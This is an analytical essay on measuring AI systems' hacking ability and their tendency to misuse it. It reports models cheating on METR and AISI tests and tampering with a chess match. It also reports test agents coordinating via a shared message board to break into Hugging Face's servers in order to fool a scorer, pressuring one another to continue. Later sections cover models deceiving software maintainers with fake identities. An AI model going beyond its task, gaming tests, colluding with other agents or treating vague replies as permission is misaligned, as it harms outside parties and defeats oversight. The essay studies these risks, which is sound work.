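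Those conditions favoured the model. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards and one important Windows protection, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)), since better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human helper might improve on them.

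Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had earlier found that the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then found that GPT-6 Astra, like its successor, solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. "Hardened" may have meant different things in the two tests, so both results can be correct. But anyone who had taken the model's failures in Irregular's test as a general limit would have wrongly expected it to fail Zero Energy.

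### Three scores for one model

A success can also mislead if the system achieved it in a way the testers did not mean to measure. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR's main figure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's success rates. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

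GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task forbade. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffolding, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
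|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The same runs can give different results depending on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in four and failing in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (4 out of 6) if the tester excludes the cheating runs. The model's horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

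The conditional analysis helps to show the problem with each rule. A model that cheats has not tried to do the task as set, so the run does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability at software work. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it skipped, although finding the bug may have taken considerable skill of another kind. Leaving the run out can overstate the model's ability, even though it seems the fairest rule, because a model may cheat mostly when a task is too hard for it. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval was so wide.

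METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Headlines based on a single figure would have differed greatly depending on the figure chosen. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Why the model cheated is a question about its propensities.

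### Whether the capability belongs to the model

All of these tests measured a model together with its scaffolding. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing the two together, because a model may lack a dangerous skill until someone puts the manual for a hacking tool into its instructions. A company that sells scaffolding made a stronger claim in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

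AISLE sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, one of the eight reconstructed the whole problem and another reconstructed part of it. Fort concludes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a company's lasting advantage in this field is "the system, not the model".

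The test gave the models a lot of help. Fort's team had already picked out the faulty function, explained its context and, in some cases, added a hint, such as a suggestion to think about what happens when a number wraps around. The models had no tools and could not run code. Fort acknowledges this and replies that good scaffolding would narrow the search in the same way. He also says the tests do not show small models finding and exploiting the flaws by themselves.

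A reader also pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it was fixed. Fort tested this and found that three models flagged the repaired code as vulnerable in all three runs, while only one model was right every time. False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose 10 functions out of 10,000 contain a flaw, and a tool catches all 10 but also flags half of the sound ones. Only 10 of its roughly 5,000 reports will be correct. Fort reasonably takes the false alarms as further proof that the system around the model matters, but a better model could also sort true reports from false ones.

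Semgrep, which makes code scanners, ran a test closer to Anthropic's conditions. It gave several models tools and the right files but did not point out the faulty function, and none of them identified either flaw. This suggests that AISLE's preparation accounted for much of its models' success. AISLE used different models and also gave them an easier task, so its results don't show how much Mythos Preview itself contributed.

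AISLE has better evidence for its system than this experiment. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the company found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. But AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that any small model would be enough. AISLE gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Anthropic gains if they believe the reverse.

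Building a working attack seems to depend more on the model than finding a flaw does. The Decoder notes that AISLE's report left open whether Mythos had an edge in building attacks, and later tests found a large gap between models. In each of the 41 tasks in Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, the model is given a flaw and has to build the attack. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. A defender who only wants to find and fix flaws may therefore manage with a cheap model that would be much less useful to an attacker.

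When judging danger, it makes sense to credit a model with what it can do with the best scaffolding a likely attacker could supply, because scaffolding is ordinary software that people can write after the model is released. Testers can try only a few versions, which is another reason to treat their results as a minimum. But the contents of the scaffolding have to be limited in some way, because any model that can copy a move would play chess at a rating of 3650 if the scaffolding ran Stockfish and gave it the answer.

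One way to measure how much the model itself contributes is to keep the scaffolding fixed and change only the model. McFadyen and colleagues did this for three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, using the same scaffolding, prompts and token limits. The newer models usually did better at the larger token limits, and since nothing else had changed, the improvement came from the models.

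## How much a system's construction tells us about its danger

We can tell from the design of Stockfish, a chess program, that it can't break into a bank's computers. On each turn it picks one move from a list of legal moves, and it returns only that move and some figures about its search. This is the strongest case for judging a program by its construction, because no amount of testing could rule out the same danger in an agent.

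### What a design can guarantee

Let *L*(*s*) be the set of legal moves in a chess position *s*, and let *f*(*s*) be the move the program chooses. The design guarantees that

*f*(*s*) ∈ *L*(*s*) for every position *s*.

A programmer can check that Stockfish can only play chess by reading the code that lists the legal moves and the code that picks one. The rest of the program doesn't affect this guarantee, including the small trained network that scores positions, whose weights are hard for anyone to interpret. If the network's scores were nonsense, Stockfish would play badly, but it would still only play chess, because its outputs are limited to legal moves.

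Tests of an agent give much weaker assurance. If an agent does no harm in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. After a million harmless tests, that limit is about three in a million, so an agent that handles 100 million tasks a year could still cause harm about 300 times a year. Unlike the guarantee for the chess program, this limit doesn't cover an attacker who looks for inputs the testers missed, because it assumes that later tasks resemble the tests.

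Chess is also unusually self-contained. In his 2021 essay *When AIs Start Hacking*, Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, points out that the game's rules, objective and results are all precisely specified, and that nothing outside the game matters to it. He expected the ambiguity of most other systems to protect them from AI hackers for a while. That protection has since weakened. Anthropic's testers, for example, needed only one loosely worded paragraph of instructions to set Mythos Preview to work on an operating system.

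The guarantee that a chess program returns only legal moves doesn't establish that the program is harmless, because it doesn't cover what people connect to the program. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The software that chose the robot's moves may have worked perfectly, since the arm did the damage. To take an unrealistic example, someone could also wire Stockfish to a chemical plant so that every knight move opened a valve.

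The guarantee also assumes that the code is correct. FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, also has a reassuring design, since it takes in a media file and puts out pictures and sound. But Carlini and colleagues report that it contained a 16-year-old flaw: a specially made file could make it write outside its proper memory. They thought this flaw would be hard to use in an attack. More serious flaws of the same general kind let attackers run their own commands, so the program can do things other than produce the outputs its designers intended.

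Mythos Preview even found such a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program meant to keep other software isolated. The monitor's programmers had used a language designed to prevent memory errors, but the flaw was in code that bypassed the language's protections. The model did not manage to build a working attack from the flaw. For small programs, mathematicians and programmers can prove that the code does what the design requires, but the work is slow. The first such proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 200,000 lines to cover fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

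An agent could have the same kind of guarantee as Stockfish. If the scaffolding accepted only legal chess moves from Mythos Preview, the model would be about as dangerous as a chess program, but it would also be useless for nearly everything people want from it. An agent that repairs software has to edit files and run commands, and an attacker needs the same commands. Guarantees by design therefore limit usefulness least in programs that need few outputs to do their job, and governments mostly worry about other programs.

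### One design, many levels of ability

An untrained language model shows how little we can learn about a system's danger from the kind of program it is. Before training, the model already has its final algorithm, size and vocabulary, but its weights are random and its output is gibberish. Training changes only the weights, so someone who knew the design but not the weights could not tell this harmless network from a trained one that attacks computers.

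Finished models also differ widely in what they can do. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and Firefox's developers had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks and got part of the way on 29 more.

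The developer saw a similar gap when it ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, its highest result, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate targets. These are the developer's own figures, but they are consistent with the result on AISI's simulated network, which Mythos Preview finished and Opus 4.6 did not. Both systems are language models that predict the next token, so that description can't be used to distinguish between their capabilities.

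Larger networks trained with more computation are generally more capable, which is why some laws use training computation as a threshold. But size is only a rough guide to capability, since an untrained network can be as large as a trained one, and better training methods can produce a more capable network with the same number of weights.

A defender of the construction view can fairly reply that the weights are part of how a system is built. The code, the weights and the input together fix the probability of every possible next token, so whatever makes Mythos Preview better than Opus 4.6 at writing attacks must be somewhere in them, but it is hard to find.

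### What people can read from weights

Reading ten billion weights at one per second would take more than 300 years, and a single weight means almost nothing by itself. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, therefore record the values a network computes as it processes text and look for combinations that occur with a recognisable idea. They then strengthen or suppress a combination to see how the output changes.

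Examining a system's internals can reveal real mechanisms. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its smaller models added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could discover that this explanation was wrong only by looking inside the model.

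The same researchers said that their methods gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those accounts covered only part of the computation. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, while an agent attacking a network may process millions of tokens.

Researchers can show that a model is able to do something by finding one pathway that does it, but to show that it cannot, they would have to exclude every combination of pathways on every input. The design of a chess program supports that kind of claim. A language model may also have no separate part for hacking. According to Carlini and colleagues, the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them. A map of the model's programming knowledge would largely be a map of both skills.

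Interpretability can add evidence about a model that testers already suspect, and it might expose a hidden mechanism that no test triggered. As of 2025, researchers were far from being able to use it to certify a large model as harmless.

### "Property X"

Some researchers look for danger in more general features of a system that would matter whatever its algorithm. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) uses "Property X" for a group of characteristics that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness. Planning here means putting together a series of actions to reach a goal, and strategic awareness means representing the world in terms of power and what the system could influence.

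Matteucci and colleagues call these characteristics intrinsically dangerous, meaning dangerous regardless of who operates the system and where. Their reasoning starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that a system that plans well towards almost any goal will tend to find that more resources help and that being switched off does not. Gaining resources makes the system more capable, which may let it model the world better and find further ways to gain power. They fear that capability and power could reinforce each other.

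But they do not think Property X is enough to make a system catastrophic. They chart AI systems by capability and Property X, and the danger is where both are high. They compare this with electricity generation, where climate damage depends on how much power a country generates and how much carbon each unit emits. A country can safely generate a lot of power if each unit emits almost no carbon. Similarly, they think AI systems low in Property X could supply most of the benefits people hope for, including new drugs and better engineering.

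To illustrate the idea, they rated several systems themselves:

| System | What it does | Property X rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | predicts the shapes of proteins | none/low |
| Tesla's driving software | steers a car | none/low |
| ChatGPT (as of 2023) | answers in text | low/medium |
| CICERO | plays the negotiation game Diplomacy | medium |
| GATO | plays video games, captions images, controls a robot arm | high |

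Property X is hard to rate because, as Matteucci and colleagues admit, it has no agreed definition and nobody can yet measure it directly. They expect experts to give similar ratings but do not test this. GATO gets the highest rating because it plans across many domains, although it was a fairly weak system that mostly imitated examples. ChatGPT's rating is based partly on its having "no agency", but the same model, with the same weights, starts to pursue tasks over many steps when it is run in a loop with tools. At least some of Property X therefore belongs to the whole agent, including its scaffolding, and a regulator who inspected only the model would miss that part.

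Their proposal for regulators also starts with capability. Because inspecting a system for Property X would be intrusive and expensive, regulators would inspect only systems that already look highly capable, judging by signs such as training computation and size.

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued against treating advanced AI as a single agent, thinks a system can be highly able without being a wilful agent. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he describes intelligence as a resource that people can spread over many separate systems, each trained and tested for its own task. He accepts that powerful agents are possible and will cause security problems, but says that their value is "surprisingly small" because other arrangements are equally capable. Grey and Segerie disagree. They think customers want results, such as a finished research project, and that a system that can change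 its plans when circumstances change will deliver more of them. AI companies now sell agents for programming and much else, which so far supports Grey and Segerie. But Drexler could still be right that agents aren't necessary, since their sales don't show that other arrangements would be less capable.

### When goal-directedness matters

Grey and Segerie say a system has agency if it consistently steers outcomes towards a target despite obstacles, regardless of how it works inside. A chess program meets this definition because it pursues checkmate whatever its opponent does. Matteucci and colleagues did not rate a chess program, but by the reasoning they gave for CICERO, which plans within a restricted domain, the chess program Stockfish could hardly score zero.

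Stockfish is not dangerous, so if it is goal-directed, goal-directedness alone cannot make a program dangerous. Grey and Segerie likewise conclude that agency is not risky on its own but becomes so in combination with other capabilities. The capability that matters most here is breadth of action, meaning how many different things a system can do to its surroundings.

Persistence towards a goal can turn an unlikely attack into a likely one. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and any single try at a step works 80% of the time. A fixed script that tries each step once completes the attack with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An agent that detects failures and makes up to three tries at each step succeeds at each step with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and at all ten with probability 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that no defender reacts.

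Stockfish is at least as persistent, but it can only try other chess moves. A language model that answers one question and stops can output any text, but it does not follow up when its advice fails. An agent with a command line is persistent and can also act in many different ways, so it may look for another route when it meets an obstacle that would stop a script.

### Language models against a chess program

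Palisade Research, a California group that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, put both kinds of program into one experiment in early 2025. It told language models to beat Stockfish at chess, which none of them could do by playing well. The journalist Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models always played black and entered their moves through a command line. They also had a scratchpad where they could write out their reasoning before each move, and the researchers could read it.

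Some of the models interfered with the game by getting another chess program to supply their moves or by tampering with the software and files that ran the match. Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, gives the rates from hundreds of trials per model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. They were the only models to try without hints from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. In one game it was losing, it wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly".

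The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models interfered. According to Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never interfered at first. After the researchers described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", both interfered more than two-thirds of the time. The released version of o1, unlike the preview, did not interfere unprompted. So the 37% describes one version of one model under one set of instructions, and closely related models can behave quite differently.

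In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López reports that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, thought it wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it used the moves available to it. López adds that nobody had properly told the models to keep to legal moves, and that breaking an explicit rule would have been an alignment problem. David Joerg of Chess.com made a related point to Klein, calling AI "extremely literal" and saying that people have to spell out the rules they want it to follow.

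Bergstrom is right that the experiment shows nothing about consciousness or guilt, and the missing instruction weakens it as evidence of disobedience. METR's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of that, because the task had forbidden some of the methods that model used. But Joerg's advice is less comforting than he seems to intend. Nobody has to give Stockfish a list of forbidden methods, but somebody who asks an agent for a result would need one and will rarely think of every method to rule out. Schneier argues in his 2021 essay that any goal people specify will be incomplete.

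Palisade itself was fairly restrained about its findings. Morris quotes its researchers as saying that AI was not close to the machine takeover of the *Terminator* films, but that they worried about companies deploying AI faster than anyone could make it safe.

Stockfish was by far the better player and pursued the win just as consistently, but only the language models could interfere with the game, because they could write commands and had a command line to run them. One reader of Schneier's blog asked why anybody would give an AI the power to modify system files. For chess, withholding that power is enough. If Palisade's software had accepted only legal moves, no model could have interfered successfully, whatever the prompt, assuming the code was correct. A programming agent, however, cannot do its work under such a restriction.

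### Hacking by search and hacking by language model

Programs had been finding security flaws for decades before Mythos Preview, many of them by search. A fuzzer takes a valid input, such as a short video, changes some of its bytes, runs the target program on the result and records any crash. More advanced fuzzers keep any altered input that makes the program run code earlier inputs had not reached, then alter it further. The method needs no information about what a video is and can test thousands of inputs a second.

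Random fuzzing, which runs a program on randomly changed inputs, is good at finding inputs that crash the program in ways nobody thought of, but poor at satisfying exact conditions. If some faulty code runs only when four bytes have one particular value, random changes to those bytes will produce that value about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) tries. At a thousand tries a second, that takes about 50 days on average.

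Symbolic execution, a different technique, solves this problem by treating the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It collects the conditions that the target program checks along a path through its code, then uses an equation solver to look for an input that meets them all. The four-byte condition becomes a single easy equation. But each yes-or-no check can double the number of paths, so 30 checks can produce more than a billion (2³⁰). As with a chess program, the tree of paths can become too large to search completely.

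In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, to see how far automatic methods could go. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, seven finalists from over 100 teams spent two years preparing their machines. On 4 August the machines played 96 rounds in Las Vegas with no human help. Each had to find flaws in software, prove them by attacking its opponents, and repair its own copies without putting them out of service.

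The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reports that Mayhem used symbolic execution to search deep paths, and that it won even though it crashed more than halfway through. Its score of 270,042 was only about 3% ahead of the runner-up's. One machine in the contest found and proved a recreated version of a notorious flaw in an email program, which researchers had written papers about because automatic tools kept missing it.

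Mayhem then became the first machine invited to the human hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference, according to DARPA (2016). It was ahead of some human teams at times but finished last of 15. Michael Walker, DARPA's programme manager, was untroubled. He compared DARPA's contest to the first all-machine chess tournament in 1970, which let weak programs compete against each other until later ones could challenge the best humans.

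Language models find flaws differently from search, and they find some that search misses. Mythos Preview read FFmpeg's code and found two parts that made incompatible assumptions, which caused trouble only for a video with one extreme feature that ordinary videos never have. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line fails only when the program is in a rare state, and a fuzzer had very little to guide it towards that state. Finding this and several other flaws in FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

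Language models also have different limits from fuzzers. They can misread code and report flaws that do not exist, whereas a crash recorded by a fuzzer is at least a real crash. Anthropic's testers therefore checked reported flaws with an existing tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. It confirmed all 112 of the flaws that Opus 4.6 had earlier found in Firefox. After finding a flaw, Mythos Preview can write an attack, test it and look for a second flaw if the first is not enough, although it could not turn every flaw it found into an attack. When a fuzzer finds a crash, a human expert has to do this work.

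That difference probably explains much of why search-based hacking caused so little public alarm. The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge attacked each other without help, but only on a simplified operating system made for the contest, which allowed programs just seven kinds of request. DARPA had also cut them off from outside networks. It presented the programme as research into automated defence, which may have affected how people saw it.

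By contrast, Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw in real software overnight and had a complete, working attack by the next morning. If Mayhem had been able to do that in 2016, bank leaders would have had reason to worry no matter how well they understood symbolic execution.

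## What a system can do and what it tends to do

The Anthropic engineers asked for a working attack and had one by the next morning. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked. Both cases required hacking skill, but the second also required a tendency to go beyond the assigned task, which a test of skill alone doesn't measure.

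### Two routes to harm

In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim. Let *W* be the event that somebody wants to cause a particular harm, *A* the event that this person gets the system to help, and *S* the event that the attempt succeeds. Then

P(harm by misuse) = P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*) × P(*S* | *W*, *A*).

When the harm comes from the system's own action, nobody has to want it. Let *O* be the event that the system meets an opportunity for the harmful action while doing something else, *T* the event that it tries, and *S*′ the event that it succeeds. Then

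P(harm by own action) = P(*O*) × P(*T* | *O*) × P(*S*′ | *O*, *T*).

The middle factor, P(*T* | *O*), is the system's propensity. In both formulas, capability enters through the last factor, which also depends on how well the target is defended.

The risk from misuse or from the system's own actions can fall to zero without the other doing so. In an invented example, the misuse factors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 1%, and the own-action factors are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.4%. If the system never tries anything harmful unasked, the 0.4% falls to zero but the 1% remains. If no ill-intentioned person can get at the system, the 1% falls to zero but the 0.4% remains, because the developer's own projects still give the system opportunities. If the system cannot succeed, both fall to zero, as they do for Stockfish when the harm is a break-in at a bank.

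Propensity also somewhat affects misuse, since a tendency to refuse harmful requests lowers P(*A* | *W*). But a determined attacker usually needs only access to a capable model, because they can keep rewording their requests and, if they have downloaded the model's weights, can retrain it to stop refusing.

OpenAI divides the problem the same way for GPT-6 Astra. It says the model needs separate safeguards against malicious users and against its own unauthorised actions.

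### Testing for both

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers test both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them for harm. Testers took up the capability tests sooner. The AI Security Institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered capabilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, and how well safeguards held up. In November 2025 the institute described alignment tests of three Anthropic models, and by April 2026 it was testing whether models would sabotage research on AI safety.

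Capability tests can also reveal propensities by accident. AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests. It counted as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model took to reach the task's goal. Every model it tested attempted this at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Such figures need careful interpretation, because a capability test pushes the model to succeed by any means, often with its safeguards off. A model that cheats under that pressure may cheat less on an office task. But it has shown that it will sometimes break a rule to finish a job, and the incident in July showed how serious such rule-breaking can be.

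### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in.

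The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July and meant each to work alone. Some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people.

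The agents found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They then found ways to run commands on the company's servers, and from there reached other systems and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until four days later.

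According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

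"Motive" here means the aim that best explains the agents' actions and written reasoning, whether or not the agents want anything in Searle's sense. The investigators' account is limited because OpenAI could redact non-public information, and because Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". But they had more than a thousand transcripts to check against, and these included the reasoning of the agents under investigation.

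When the news broke, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Mother Jones that OpenAI had removed the safeguards and that the system "was doing the type of thing it was being tested to do". She is right that a hacking test with the safeguards off is weak evidence of how often the same model would attack someone during ordinary work. But the task was to attack one particular program, and agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside that task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and described Hugging Face as an unrelated external service, but continued because the goal was to find a solution.

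The tendency to attack looks weak or strong depending on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, then at most 3.5% of them joined. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% quickly joined. The two figures describe different situations, since most of the agents launched never found the board, and those that did found hundreds of others already at work.

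The agents also influenced each other. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Testing the agents one at a time would not have exposed them to this pressure, so it could have found a much lower rate of attacks than the group produced.

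### Goals with something left out

Bruce Schneier described this kind of harm a month before it happened. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, he imagines asking someone to get him a coffee. A person would pour a cup or buy one nearby, and would know without being told not to buy a coffee plantation, order a cup for next month or tear one out of a stranger's hands. Schneier argues that it's impossible to list every such restriction, and that a creative AI will find actions people forgot to rule out. For example, it might hack an airline because a flight is listed as sold out. "Malicious intent is not required", he writes, though he adds that, as far as anyone knew at the time, AI had not yet done anything like this.

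The same incomplete instruction can be harmless for one system and dangerous for another. Suppose a list of forbidden methods covers 99% of the harmful shortcuts to a goal. A system that can carry out 100 of those shortcuts has about one left, while a system that can carry out 10,000 has about a hundred, even if it is no more inclined to take them.

After the incident, Schneier wrote in Foreign Policy that the model took somebody else's solution because it did not understand how that differed from solving the puzzle. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) similarly wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The transcripts published in August count against this part of the explanation, because many agents recognised that they were out of bounds and went ahead anyway. Schneier's main point still holds, since nothing suggests that the agents meant to harm Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls their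 actions a by-product of attempts to solve the test. But spelling out a limit may not be enough if an agent can recognise it and still cross it.

AISI has evidence on both sides of this question. In July 2026 it found that agents in its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but had not explicitly told them how they could use the open internet, which may have contributed to their behaviour. That fits Schneier's account well. In September, AISI tried clearer instructions in a simulation.

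### Trying and succeeding

The simulation gave models a chance to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people then install. The targets were outside the assigned task. AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, and no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive the developers of the targeted software, and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

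AISI then reworded the instructions to permit attacks only on a list of local systems. According to Help Net Security, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

It is tempting to read the first two figures as showing that Astra is more than four times as inclined to attack as Sol. But a model has to try and then succeed, so

P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries),

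and the completion rate alone can't separate the two. Suppose Astra tried in 40% of its runs and succeeded in 73% of those, which gives 29.2%. Sol's 6.3% could then have come about in very different ways:

| Sol tries in | Sol succeeds in this share of its tries | Sol compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% of runs | 73% | equally able, much less inclined to attack |
| 40% of runs | 16% | equally inclined, much less able |
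| 63% of runs | 10% | more inclined, far less able |

The completion rates set a minimum for how often each system tried. Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of its runs, which is a high rate for something nobody requested. Sol must have tried in at least 6.3% of its runs, but it could have tried in nearly all of them.

Other evidence suggests that ability accounts for some of the gap. Help Net Security reported that Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network when told to attack it, while Sol never did. The models also seem to differ in propensity. AISI said that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, including steps short of a finished attack. But a weaker model may be worse at creating convincing false identities, so even these partial steps depend on ability.

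Several further figures would help to separate the two:

- The share of runs in which each model took a first step towards the attack, whether or not it got further. Testers would have to fix in advance what counts as a first step.
- Each model's success rate when testers order it to carry out the same attack. This measures ability directly, though a model that attacks only when the target looks easy will do better on its own attempts than on ordered ones.
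- The number of runs per model, without which nobody can say how much of the gap might be luck.
- The rates in runs where the model's reasoning shows that it suspected a simulation and in runs where it doesn't. AISI considers such suspicion the main limitation of its results, since a model might behave differently if it thought the targets were real.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This result is hard to interpret, because a well-behaved assistant should ask, but asking is almost useless if the assistant treats a vague reply as a yes. AISI could find out whether asking really restrains Astra by repeating the test with a reply that plainly says no.

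Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one test, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. These results are compatible with AISI's, because a propensity is a tendency in a given kind of situation. Astra could behave better than Sol in an office and still behave worse when attacking somebody else's software is the best way to finish a task. A general claim that one model is "better aligned" than another averages over situations, and the average depends on which ones the tester chose.

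### Two models held back for different reasons

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of what it could do, even though it judged the model the best-behaved it had trained. OpenAI, by contrast, acted on what a model tended to do. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

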